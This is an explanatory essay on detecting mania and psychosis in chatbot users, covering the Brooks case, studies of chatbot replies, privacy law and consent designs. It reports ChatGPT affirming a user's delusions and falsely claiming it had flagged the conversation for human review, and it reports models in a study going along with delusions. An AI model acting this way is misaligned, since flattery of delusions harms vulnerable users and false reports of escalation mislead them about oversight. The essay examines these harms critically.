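Allan Brooks, a Canadian father, talked intensely with ChatGPT for nearly a month in 2025. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Brooks became convinced he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self showed he couldn't die.

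*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of the conversation with Brooks's permission. Adler ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers on the transcript afterwards, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's replies. These flags concerned the chatbot's behaviour, not whether Brooks was ill. One known case also can't show how often the same tools would flag harmless replies to other people.

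It is unclear whether OpenAI was using these classifiers on live conversations at the time. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Khaleej Times' reprint of the New York Times investigation, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he tried to report it through ChatGPT. It told him it had marked the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident", but it could not do that. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he wrote again, the reply was a general explanation of why chatbots make mistakes. A company that sets up human review therefore also has to make sure the chatbot describes it accurately and that users' own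 reports reach someone who can act on them.

Human reviewers may correct some of a classifier's mistakes, but there are too few of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review. Screening every user for mania and psychosis could take tens of thousands more reviewers. Reviewers also see only text, which may be enough to recognize an obvious short story but often not to tell whether a person is ill.

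Review also means that strangers read very private messages. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were already reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those prompts contained sensitive personal information.

In the most serious cases, ChatGPT tells people to seek emergency help themselves. OpenAI also says it may revoke access if it detects that someone could be planning violence. Sending emergency services to a user would be a much bigger step. The company may not know where the person is, and an encounter with the police can be fatal. Adler mentions another distressed ChatGPT user who died in April 2025 in what Adler calls "suicide-by-cop". Before sending emergency services, a company would need evidence of immediate danger, such as a stated plan to hurt someone, which usage signals can't provide.

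### Safe replies for everyone

A company could instead train its chatbot to respond safely to any message that sounds delusional or sleep-deprived, without storing a personal baseline or risk score for each user. The chatbot would still have to judge whether a message was sincere or part of a story, but a mistake would affect only one conversation and leave no label on the user's account.

Aquilina and colleagues compared this approach with assessing the user first. A language model played 30 characters, some with delusions and some with distress alone, in 16-turn conversations. Without special safety instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of their replies to the delusional characters. The figure was 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models.

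The researchers then tried several additions to the four weaker models:

- Safety instructions in every conversation seemed to reduce the confirmation of delusions, but the difference could have been due to chance.
- Assessing the user's distress before each reply did not reduce it. The models recognised the distress in nearly every case, then often went along with the delusion anyway.
- Assessing whether the user was delusional, and then writing a recommendation for how to reply, clearly reduced it.

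The assessments were unreliable. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged delusions in 62% of the turns that contained none, while OLMo 3 7B missed them in 80% of the turns that contained them.

In the last method, the models assessed only the current conversation and did not need to know when the user normally sleeps or how they wrote last year. Its success is therefore not a strong argument for detecting who is ill. The two strongest models hardly needed the extra step. For a company with a model that good, safe replies for everyone are a better starting point than profiling. Safe replies don't have to be cold. GPT-5.5 was about as safe as Claude Haiku 4.5 but less dismissive of users' feelings (0.38 against 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2).

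A company can also check the chatbot's replies instead of assessing its users' health, as Adler did with the Brooks transcript. In a post on its Alignment Blog, OpenAI describes using AI judges to find its models' mistakes across millions of conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest using a classifier to detect risky replies and trigger a safer rewrite before the user sees them. These systems still read private messages, but they don't have to infer that anyone has an illness.

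Safe replies alone would not protect some users, especially those with hypomania. A user might ask for a business plan on Monday, a comparison of loans on Tuesday and a resignation letter on Wednesday, each time at 4 a.m. None of these requests is delusional, and helpful answers could bring the user closer to a decision they will regret. The chatbot could recognise the problem only if it had access to the conversations from the other nights.

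Good replies also can't reach someone who has stopped writing, and they don't arrange treatment. Some delusions may be harder to answer safely than those in the tests. Aquilina and colleagues covered emotional dependence on AI, sentient AI and spiritual missions, but not persecution. A user who says that a neighbour is spying on them may be right, and the chatbot can't check.

If usage signals flagged a user as at risk of mania or psychosis, the best responses to try would probably be to ask about sleep and suggest waiting a few days before signing anything. Neither would do much harm to someone who was only up late with a deadline.

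## Privacy and the law on inferring illness from usage

Before its chatbot can ask a flagged user about sleep, a company has to infer something about that person's mental health. In the EU and Washington State, this inference probably counts as health data even if it is based only on timestamps, and the company would usually need the user's consent to make it. But other laws require chatbot companies to notice users in danger or to interrupt very long sessions. In New York and California, the requirements to detect danger cover suicide and self-harm, not mania or psychosis.

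### Why even a wrong guess is sensitive

A company could conclude from seemingly harmless data, such as the times at which someone wrote to a chatbot, that the user has hardly slept and may be manic. It would then hold information that many people would not tell their employer. The user never disclosed this information and may not know it themselves.

Most such guesses would also be wrong, because so few users are ill. A false label can do much the same harm as a true one, for example in a child custody dispute. It is also hard to disprove, since people rarely have records showing that they weren't manic at a particular time.

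### From the log to the reviewer

This invented example follows one user's data through a detector. The last column lists people who could plausibly get hold of the data at each stage.

| Stage | Example | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Messages at 1.10, 2.40 and 4.05 a.m., with their text | Engineers, contractors who read chats, anyone with the user's password |
| Feature | Longest gap that day: under three hours | Data analysts, outside analytics firms |
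| Score | Risk of mania: 0.83 | Other teams in the company, including advertising |
| Stored note | "Possible mania, sleeping very little" | Support staff, courts, police |
| Review | Someone reads the note and the conversation | The reviewer, and anyone the reviewer alerts |

Each step from the logs to the note leaves less data, but the data become easier to misuse. A thief who stole a million risk scores could sort them to find the people most likely to have been ill, without having to work that out from the logs. In 2020 a hacker who had stolen records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, threatened to publish patients' therapy notes unless the patients paid.

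Advertisers could profit from the score without seeing it, because the company could use it to choose which adverts to show, and someone in a manic episode may be unusually willing to spend. Insurers would need to obtain a person's records, for example by asking an applicant to release them or by seeking them in a dispute over a claim. US law stops most health insurers from charging people more because they are ill, but that rule does not cover life or disability insurance.

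Courts can override a company's promise to delete data. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the order stood for several months. US police generally need a warrant to read stored messages. But the Stored Communications Act lets investigators obtain records of "session times and durations" with only a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval. A mania detector would rely on these usage signals. How far the Act covers chatbots is unsettled.

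A chatbot agent that shops or answers email through the user's accounts could add purchases and correspondence to the log. These records would help a detector because they could reveal reckless spending that the user never mentions. They would also include messages from people who never agreed to have their data collected, such as a sister who emails to ask whether the user is still taking their lithium.

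### The GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from processing health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Its definition of health data covers personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health, and its preamble mentions disease risk as well as disease.

The EU's Court of Justice has read the rules on sensitive data broadly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the ban on processing such data applies even if the information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it. In 2024 it ruled that online orders for pharmacy medicines were health data, even when no prescription was needed and the customer might have been buying for someone else. Neither case involved a chatbot, but both rulings would seem to cover a mania score. The same usage log could therefore be ordinary personal data when a company uses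 it to plan server capacity, and health data when the company uses it to look for mania.

A chatbot company could most easily use the exception for explicit consent. Another exception protects a person's vital interests, but only if they are physically or legally unable to consent. That exception might cover a single emergency, but not routine screening of millions of people. The exception for medical care applies to professionals bound by secrecy, which the staff of most chatbot companies are not.

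Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Making a chatbot's replies slightly less enthusiastic probably doesn't have such effects, but suspending an account or alerting a relative might. Having a person review each decision may not avoid the restriction if the reviewer nearly always follows the risk score. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. When a decision covered by Article 22 uses health data, the company needs either the user's explicit consent or a specific law that allows it.

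The company would almost certainly need to complete a data protection impact assessment before it started, because Article 35 requires one for large-scale processing of health data. The assessment must explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, what could go wrong for users and how the company will prevent it. If the risk remains high despite those measures, the company must consult the regulator. A detector whose flags are right less than 1% of the time would be hard to defend as proportionate, at least if it screened everyone.

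Users can also ask for a copy of the data a company holds about them, which would normally include any risk score, and can have errors corrected. It is less clear how correction would work when the score is a probability, such as 0.83.

### Whether the AI Act covers text or typing rhythm

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on emotion recognition, which cover only systems that infer emotions from biometric data. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, written text is not biometric data, but keystrokes are, because the way a person types is a behavioural characteristic, like the way they walk. The rules would probably not cover a detector that used only message text and session times, but they could cover one that timed individual key presses, as the BiAffect keyboard does.

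Coverage also depends on what the system infers. The guidelines interpret "emotion" broadly, but they exclude detecting whether a person is sick or tired from emotion recognition. A system that inferred elation from fast typing would be covered, while one that classified a user as "probably manic" directly from typing might not be. A regulator could reasonably object that the second system had inferred an elated mood as an intermediate step.

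Even where the rules apply, they ban emotion recognition only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Other uses count as high-risk and carry duties such as risk management and human oversight. An amendment has postponed those duties until December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review.

The Act also bans some forms of social scoring. The guidelines exempt platforms that use relevant data to profile users for safety, provided that any unfavourable treatment is proportionate to the user's misbehaviour. A manic user may have done nothing wrong, so a suspension would be harder to justify than a gentler reply.

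A detector that is exempt from all these rules still has to comply with data protection law, as the European Commission and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* both note. For a system based on text and timestamps, the GDPR is the main obstacle.

### US privacy law

HIPAA, the main US federal law on medical privacy, covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the firms that handle data for them. It generally doesn't cover a company that offers a chatbot to the public, though many Americans assume it protects all their health information. HIPAA therefore protects a psychiatrist's note that a patient is manic, but usually not a chatbot company's guess about the same person.

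The Washington State Legislature passed the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) to close this gap. The act protects information about a person's "past, present, or future" mental health, including anything a company works out from non-health data with an algorithm. It defines "collect" to include "infer", so inferring a condition counts as collecting health data. Keystroke patterns count as health data if they can identify someone.

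A company may collect such data only with consent or to the extent needed to provide something the user has asked for. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet has not asked for mania screening, so the company would probably need consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The company needs separate consent to share the data, and users can have the data deleted, including from backups. People can sue over violations under the state's consumer protection law.

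Research is exempt if an ethics board or similar independent body has approved it, it is in the public interest, and it follows other privacy laws. Researchers could therefore study a detector under fewer restrictions than a company would face in running one.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' email addresses and answers to health questions with Facebook, Snapchat and other advertising companies, despite promising to keep them private. The FTC treated even the email addresses as sensitive, because they revealed that someone had sought therapy. In 2024 it brought a similar case against the telehealth company Cerebral, which agreed to pay more than $7 million and to stop using health information for most advertising.

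In both cases the FTC objected to what the companies did with the data, not to their having it. A chatbot company that promised never to use mania scores for advertising and then used them that way could face the same kind of action.

### Laws that require companies to notice distress

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven US states with laws on companion chatbots by mid-2026, although it gives the total as twelve. New York's was among the first. The New York State Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and for referring users to a crisis service. Companies that break the law risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

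California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) contains a similar duty and lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must also report how many crisis referrals they made each year, without including information that identifies users. California strengthened its rules for children in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A California State Senate release describes a narrower duty, which applies only when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or the company knows that a child has harmed themselves.

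China's measures on human-like AI services go furthest. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a provider must respond to "extreme emotions" with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. A provider that detects a threat to someone's life or a risk of major financial loss must step in and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Users must supply such a contact when they register.

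| Law | In force from | What the company must respond to | Rule on long use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm | Notice every three hours that the chatbot isn't human |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm | Break reminder every three hours, for known minors |
| California, SB 1119 | 2027 at the earliest | Threats of self-harm by children | Default time limits for minors |
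| China | July 2026 | Extreme emotions, danger to life, major financial loss, dependence | Reminder after every two hours |

Neither SB 243 nor the New York law mentions mania or psychosis. The Chinese measures could cover both, since a manic user may well show extreme emotions and be about to lose a lot of money. But they exclude question-answering services and work assistants, so a general chatbot might fall outside them. California's definition is broader, because it depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts this with Oregon's definition, which depends on how the chatbot behaves.

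Most of these duties don't require a long-term profile. A session timer can trigger a break reminder, and a company can detect a suicidal statement from the current conversation. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), China's draft rules would have gone further by requiring providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, provided they protected privacy. The final measures still mention signs of dependence, but sources differ on whether the two-hour reminder depends on them. Latham & Watkins describes the reminder as a response to such signs, while Just Security describes it as a rule for users of any age.

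The Chinese measures also bar providers from sharing a user's conversations with third parties without explicit consent, unless the law allows it, and require separate consent to train models on sensitive information. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small for a large company.

SB 1119 creates a different pressure to profile people. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. The second option, like giving safe replies to every user, requires no guesses about anyone.

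Washington's companion-chatbot law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a protocol for self-harm, but the state's My Health My Data Act restricts inferences about mental health. A company could reasonably argue that the chatbot law permits it to look for signs of self-harm, but this argument would not easily extend to mania.

### When a detector becomes a medical device

Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. US law covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and the EU's definition also includes monitoring and prediction. A company that advertised a chatbot as able to "spot the early signs of mania" would probably be selling a medical device in both places. In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from an independent body before it goes on sale.

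A reminder to rest after three hours of writing would probably not count as a medical device under US law, which exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating a disease. The law is less clear about a feature that a company calls a wellness tool but builds and tests to recognise mania. A disclaimer might not be enough to exempt it, since regulators can look at other evidence of what the maker intended.

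If a company checks its detector against psychiatrists' diagnoses and publishes the results, the detector looks more like a medical device. Companies may therefore think it legally safer to make vague claims and do little testing, though users would be better off with specific claims and more testing.

### Samaritans Radar and Facebook

In October 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched an app called Samaritans Radar. People who signed up received an email when someone they followed on Twitter posted a phrase such as "hate myself" or "need someone to talk to". The app scanned people's tweets without their consent and did not tell them when it flagged one.

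The tweets were public, but many users objected that the app drew strangers' attention to people at their most vulnerable, and that a bully or a stalker could sign up as easily as a friend. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and closed it permanently the next year. The UK's data protection regulator thought the app had risked causing distress and had probably not complied with the law.

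In 2017, Facebook began testing software in the US to detect suicidal posts. Later that year it extended the software to most other countries, but not the EU. The software scored posts and their comments, since friends asking "Are you OK?" can be a warning sign. Trained staff reviewed the posts with the highest scores. They could show the person who posted sources of help or, in urgent cases, call the emergency services.

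In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the system had helped emergency workers reach about 3,500 people in a year. We can't judge its accuracy without knowing how many of them were in danger and how many people the system missed. In 2020 the company introduced a limited version in Europe. It could make harmful posts less visible, but because of privacy law it did not refer them to staff who might call for help.

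The two systems differed most in who received the flag. Samaritans sent it to the user's acquaintances, about whom it knew nothing, while Facebook sent it to trained staff. Only Facebook's system remained in use. A chatbot company would have less justification than either for scanning without consent, because its users write in private.

### Ways to keep less data

A company could reduce the risks to privacy in several ways, each with a drawback. Nobody appears to have compared these designs in a mania or psychosis detector, so the assessments below are inferences from how detectors work.

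| Design | Who can no longer get the data | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Score calculated on the user's device | Staff, and courts or police who ask the company | Checking errors; combining phone and laptop use |
| Coarse features, such as one number a day | Anyone hoping to reconstruct the user's nights | Detail about sessions; all evidence from text |
| Short retention | Thieves and courts who arrive later | Investigating complaints; retesting old flags |
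| No human access | Reviewers | Correction of obvious mistakes |
| Ban on other uses | Advertisers, insurers, other teams | No accuracy, but outsiders must check compliance |

Calculating the score on the phone does not keep it private if the phone then asks the company's servers to use a more cautious model, because the request reveals the result to the company. To avoid this, the phone would have to respond without contacting the servers, for instance by showing a message about sleep. The company would still have the conversations on its servers unless the chatbot also ran on the phone.

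A company can maintain a user's personal baseline, which takes months to build, while keeping each day's data only briefly. The running average in an EWMA control chart can be updated from just yesterday's average and today's value. To set the chart's limits, the company also needs the user's long-term mean and standard deviation, which it can update from three stored numbers: the count of days, the sum of the values and the sum of their squares. It could then delete each day's figure overnight.

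The drawback is that the company could not reconstruct why it flagged a user who later complained. It also could not test a better method on old data. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries only for a limited time, which involves a similar trade-off.

Fully automated detection keeps strangers from reading users' messages, but it suits only mild responses. If a company wanted to suspend accounts or alert relatives, the GDPR's limits on automated decisions would push it to involve people with real power to overrule the risk score. Those people would need to see enough of the conversation to judge whether the score is right.

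Banning other uses of the data doesn't make the detector less accurate, so it is the easiest of these measures to justify. If the ban extended to training, the company would need further consent to use the detector's mistakes to improve it. The ban would also need outside auditors, since users can't tell whether a casino advert appeared by chance or because of their data. A company's own ban doesn't bind a court, so data that would do serious harm in a lawsuit are safest if the company never stores them.

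## Consent and autonomy

People with psychosis or bipolar disorder disagree about whether monitoring would help them, but most want to decide for themselves whether to use it. An episode can take away the awareness they need to make that decision well. For people who already have a diagnosis, the best answer is probably a plan they write while they are well. Such a plan can't protect someone in a first episode, who has had no reason to write one.

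### What people with psychosis say

The most detailed evidence comes from CONNECT, the British relapse study. In 2022 and 2023, Emily Eisner and colleagues interviewed 58 people with psychosis once each, typically for about 43 minutes. All were patients of mental health services in six parts of the UK. The researchers explained what a phone and a watch could record and how an algorithm might use the data to predict relapse. The participants had not tried the system, so they were guessing how they would feel about it.

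In *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse*, participants disagreed about data collection. Of the 58, 43 acknowledged possible privacy problems, but 25 had little concern about passive sensing. Seven strongly objected to it, and one of them compared it to wearing a wire.

Location tracking bothered people most, with 20 participants uneasy about it. They worried that clinicians would judge them for visiting a pub, a drug dealer or an abusive partner. One thought he might become paranoid and start leaving his phone at home. But others wanted the system to record exactly where they were. A man who had heard voices telling him where to drive thought this would have helped his parents find him. Similar worries would probably arise with chatbots, because people tell them about drinking and affairs, even though a chatbot may not record their movements.

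In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, almost all of the same participants agreed that using the algorithm should be voluntary and not a condition of getting care. Several worried less about false alarms than about missed relapses, because a nurse could phone and they could explain that they were fine. A chatbot company has no nurse who knows the user and could make that call.

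Others feared that an alert would put them in hospital against their will. One participant's mother had once misread the situation and called the care team, who came prepared to detain the participant. The mother had to write to the hospital to explain her mistake before the participant could leave. A chatbot's alert could lead a worried relative to make the same mistake.

A larger survey of 309 people in the UK found similar divisions. *Service Users' Views on Digital Remote Monitoring for Psychosis* (Zhang, Eisner and colleagues, 2026) asked them how they would feel about university researchers collecting passive data about them. About 43% would be comfortable and 24% uncomfortable, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Only four of 20 kinds of data had majority support: heart rate, sleep, mood and fears of deteriorating. People might be less willing to share such data with a company.

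*Patient Perspectives on AI-Driven Predictions of Schizophrenia Relapses* (Yoo, Woo and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to chatbot monitoring. It reports interviews with 28 people with schizophrenia about software that predicts relapse from Facebook posts. Many feared that knowing about the software would feed their paranoia. One said he would be furious and feel powerless if it sent a prediction straight to his psychiatrist.

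Yet many of these participants already relied on other people to notice a relapse. One regularly asks her husband whether he heard something too, and often he hasn't. Participants were fairly tolerant of false alarms that led to a conversation like this. Seven of them later tried a prototype on their own Facebook data, and their feedback suggested the prototype could help start such conversations.

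### What people with bipolar disorder and chatbot users say

*Improving the Utility, Safety, and Ethical Use of a Passive Mood-Tracking App* (Astill Wright, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports on three online focus groups with 17 people with bipolar disorder, who mainly wanted an app to help them manage their own condition. Many would not share their data with clinicians in real time, but most would share it afterwards to guide treatment. They suggested that users write a crisis plan while well, which the app would show them when they were ill, and choose one or two people for the app to notify.

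Participants also foresaw problems with using the app during an episode. Someone who became paranoid might delete it, and someone whose mood was high might show their data to strangers. All 17 participants were interested in mood tracking, so people with bipolar disorder in general may be less keen.

Chatbot users have given their views on crisis responses, but mainly about suicide. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave average importance ratings of 4.16 to crisis detection and 4.34 to openness about the limits of privacy.

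Participants disagreed about what should happen after risk is detected. When they ranked six replies to a user who discloses suicidal thoughts, 22% ranked connecting the user to a human immediately first and 25% ranked it last. The researchers also scored how strongly participants preferred crisis resources or a human to further conversation with the chatbot. The score was 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with such thoughts and 0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk.

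About a fifth of the participants said they used AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and would have had to leave him without care during a hospital stay. If a chatbot called for help whenever it flagged a risk, such users might stop confiding in it.

The general public may be more open to monitoring. In Iris Telehealth's survey of 1,000 US consumers (*New survey americans surprisingly open to ai mental health monitoring*), 49% would let AI monitor their mental health for early signs of a crisis, but 73% wanted humans to make all final decisions about care. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and most respondents have probably never had an episode of mania or psychosis.

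### The case for acting without a request

Because insight fades during an episode, those who most need help may be the least likely to ask for it. By the time someone recognises that they were manic, they may have spent their savings or left their job. Making a chatbot slightly less enthusiastic about grand plans does very little harm to a wrongly flagged user. The company already decides how enthusiastic its chatbot is, and it can change this with every new model without asking each user.

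The best objection is that a change this minor could apply to everyone. Flagging people is useful only for responses that would help a manic user but annoy too many others, such as suggesting a two-day wait before any large purchase. The user would notice such a response, so the company might as well explain it.

Supporters of unrequested monitoring can argue that signs of hypomania may appear only over several nights. This is a good reason to look across conversations, but not to do so secretly.

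### The case against

If a company screened everyone, nearly all its flags would be wrong. Many of the people it flagged would be working intensely, practising an unfamiliar religion or developing an unusual idea. A founder in the week of a product launch may sleep four hours a night and talk about changing the world without being manic.

People flagged by mistake would find it very hard to contest a hidden change in the chatbot's replies. If a physics student describes a new idea at 3 a.m. and the replies are less encouraging than usual, she can't tell whether the idea is weak or the system has flagged her, and she might abandon good work. Unlike a new model, which changes the replies for everyone, a flag singles her out because of an illness she doesn't have.

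Secret monitoring could also make persecutory fears worse. A user who believed that a company was secretly assessing their mind would be right, and a doctor could no longer honestly reassure them. Users who found out might switch to a model without safeguards that runs on their own computer. Nobody seems to have measured how many would leave, but *Smartphones in mental health*, a 2020 review, reports that a significant minority of patients interested in apps don't want to be tracked.

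Keeping monitoring secret may not prevent it from frightening people, because leaks, lawsuits and requests for personal data could all reveal it. Even a dispute about consent can damage trust. CrisisTalk describes the backlash in 2023 against Koko, a mental health company, for allegedly using GPT-3 to support about 4,000 people without their informed consent. Koko's co-founder disputes the allegation.

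A chatbot can disagree with users openly without taking control away from them. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that chatbots should keep talking to people who see a chatbot as their best available help, but should recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects. Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues rated honesty about uncertainty and respectful pushback as more important than warmth. A chatbot can therefore say something unwelcome without being asked, as long as the user can see what it is doing and refuse the advice.

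### Four ways to arrange consent

The table compares four arrangements for a system that keeps a baseline for each person and flags changes from it. The assessments are inferences, because nobody appears to have compared these arrangements in a chatbot.

| Arrangement | Who it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On by default, unannounced | Everyone | Users can't object to what they don't know about |
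| On by default, disclosed | Everyone who doesn't switch it off | Many people will miss or misunderstand the notice |
| Opt-in | People who expect to need it | It misses most first episodes |
| A plan written while well | People who know their own warning signs | It takes effort, and the user may reject it when ill |

Screening users without telling them is the hardest approach to justify, and EU law would probably rule it out. Disclosure helps only if people understand what the company can infer. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) argues that accepting terms of service once is not enough, since people can't foresee that a chat about poor sleep may reveal their psychiatric history. It suggests explaining the risks during the conversation, as they change.

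Screening only people who opt in greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose that 5,000 of a million users have bipolar disorder and that a fifth of them opt in. At the accuracy assumed in the earlier examples, the system would correctly flag about 92 of those 1,000 people in a given week and wrongly flag about 106. Screening the whole million would catch about six times as many cases but raise more than a thousand times as many false alarms. The two case totals come from different kinds of estimate, so the comparison between them is only rough.

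People may also change their minds after opting in. When the CONNECT researchers asked how often a system should renew consent, monthly was the most popular answer. Monthly renewal would give someone who opted in while well a chance to opt out before the next episode.

### A plan the user writes while well

Psychiatry already has ways for people to make decisions in advance. A psychiatric advance directive sets out which treatments someone wants or refuses, and whom to contact, if they become too ill to decide. Its legal force varies, and in some places doctors can override it. A joint crisis plan is similar, but the patient and their clinicians agree on it. An early-warning-sign plan lists the first signs of that person's episodes and what to do about each one.

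Trials of advance directives and crisis plans have had mixed results. In a French trial of 394 people recently hospitalized involuntarily (Tinland and colleagues, 2022), peer workers who had experienced mental illness themselves helped half of the participants write directives. Over the next year, 27% of that group had another involuntary stay, compared with 40% of the others. But an English trial of joint crisis plans with 569 participants (Thornicroft and colleagues, 2013) found almost no difference (18% against 20%). Some of its sites had not fully put the plans into practice, which suggests that having a written plan has little effect by itself.

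The evidence on early warning signs is more directly relevant to mania. In a trial of 69 people with bipolar disorder, Perry and colleagues (1999) taught one group to recognise their own first symptoms and seek treatment quickly. A quarter of the comparison group had a manic relapse within 17 weeks, compared with 65 weeks for the trained group. The training did not clearly delay depression. Participants had 7 to 12 sessions with a psychologist and could turn to a clinic, so a form in a chatbot's settings might achieve much less.

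A chatbot plan could use rules the user has chosen instead of a general score for mania. This one is invented:

| If this happens | The chatbot should |
|---|---|
| I write after 2 a.m. three nights running | Ask how I have slept |
| I say I slept under four hours and feel wonderful | Show me my note about last spring |
| I ask about a loan that week | Suggest waiting two days and talking to my sister |
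| The late nights continue for a week | Message my sister |

The user can check these rules herself and leave out signs that mean nothing in her case, such as writing about religion. If she triggers a rule during a busy week at work, she has met a condition she set, and the company has not labelled her as ill.

In 2017 SANE Australia, a mental health organisation, announced an app that would have automated part of such a plan. According to Medical Xpress' *Smartphone data could help monitor bipolar disorder* (2017), the app would monitor for early signs of mania, such as phone use throughout the night, and alert two people the user had named, usually a doctor and a relative. A trial with 400 people was due to start that July. The announcement gives no results, so it doesn't show whether the alerts were accurate or helped anyone.

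Some CONNECT participants preferred a nearby contact who could visit and see whether the alert was wrong. One thought a message about his low mood would frighten his wife. A participant in the bipolar focus groups pointed out that an abusive partner could misuse the information. A chatbot company should therefore let users change their contact at any time, and tell the contact how often alerts are wrong.

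### When the user switches monitoring off during an episode

Suppose the woman who wrote that plan has slept badly for four nights. When the chatbot asks about her sleep, she says she has never felt better and switches monitoring off. She may be manic, or she may have a deadline and be tired of the question. Switching it off is only weak evidence of illness, because people who are well also have good reasons to do it.

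She could have asked the company in advance to ignore her. Psychiatrists call this a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. The argument for honoring it is that she foresaw this exact situation and understood her illness better then than she can now. But she may also have changed her mind for good reasons, and mania doesn't automatically make someone unable to decide. The chatbot company can't assess whether she still has the capacity to make this decision, as a clinician could.

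*Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse* suggests that patients could record in advance whether monitoring should continue if they lose capacity. This may work in a clinic, but for a chatbot the user's current decision should probably win. The GDPR also lets people withdraw consent at any time. The company could handle her request like this:

1. It shows her the note she wrote while well and asks once whether she still wants to switch off.
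2. If she says yes, it stops monitoring immediately.
3. It offers to tell her sister that monitoring is off, but sends nothing if she declines.
4. It keeps giving her the same safe replies as everyone else.

Under this procedure, some manic users will switch detection off and come to harm. A delay of two or three days might protect a few of them, but it would also hold up someone trying to hide her messages from a controlling partner. A determined user could get around the delay in a minute by opening another chatbot.

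### Who would be misjudged most often

No study appears to have measured how often a chatbot detector would wrongly flag people in different groups. CONNECT participants gave examples of their own habits that sensors might misread. One sleeps until 1 p.m. two or three times a week for pleasure, and another goes out for only about ten minutes a day. The following comparison is inferred from how the signals work.

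People on rotating shifts are probably the most likely to be wrongly flagged because of when they use a chatbot, since their baselines will be wrong every time the rota changes. Ramadan could cause a similar problem, because many Muslims get up before dawn to eat for a month. Some autistic people and people with ADHD may also sleep irregularly or spend days absorbed in one subject. These habits can look like hypomania, and comparing people with their own baselines won't prevent false flags if each new interest begins suddenly.

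Text-based detection may misjudge religious minorities and people writing in a second language most often. Psychiatrists usually don't count a belief as a delusion if it is ordinary in the person's own culture, but a language model trained on little writing from a small church might treat a member's report of prophecy as a symptom. A model could also mistake a second-language writer's simpler sentences for a sign of illness. A Muslim nurse who works shifts and writes in her third language could trigger several signals at once, so requiring the signals to agree would not protect her much.

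### Seeing and correcting a flag

Users can correct a flag only if they know about it and understand it. They can check a statement such as "You have written after 2 a.m. on four of the past five nights", but not a score such as "Risk of mania: 0.83". A nurse who saw that statement could reply that she is working nights until June. The system could then ignore the timing of her late messages until June, while still responding to anything she said about not sleeping during the day.

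The company should also show what the flag changed, such as a switch to another model, and let the user undo it. For mild responses, it could accept the user's word that they are well. Some manic users would wrongly say they were well, but they would still get safe replies. If the company suspended an account, a person with the power to reverse the decision should hear the appeal. An alert to a relative can't be undone, so the company would also need to send a correction if the flag was wrong.

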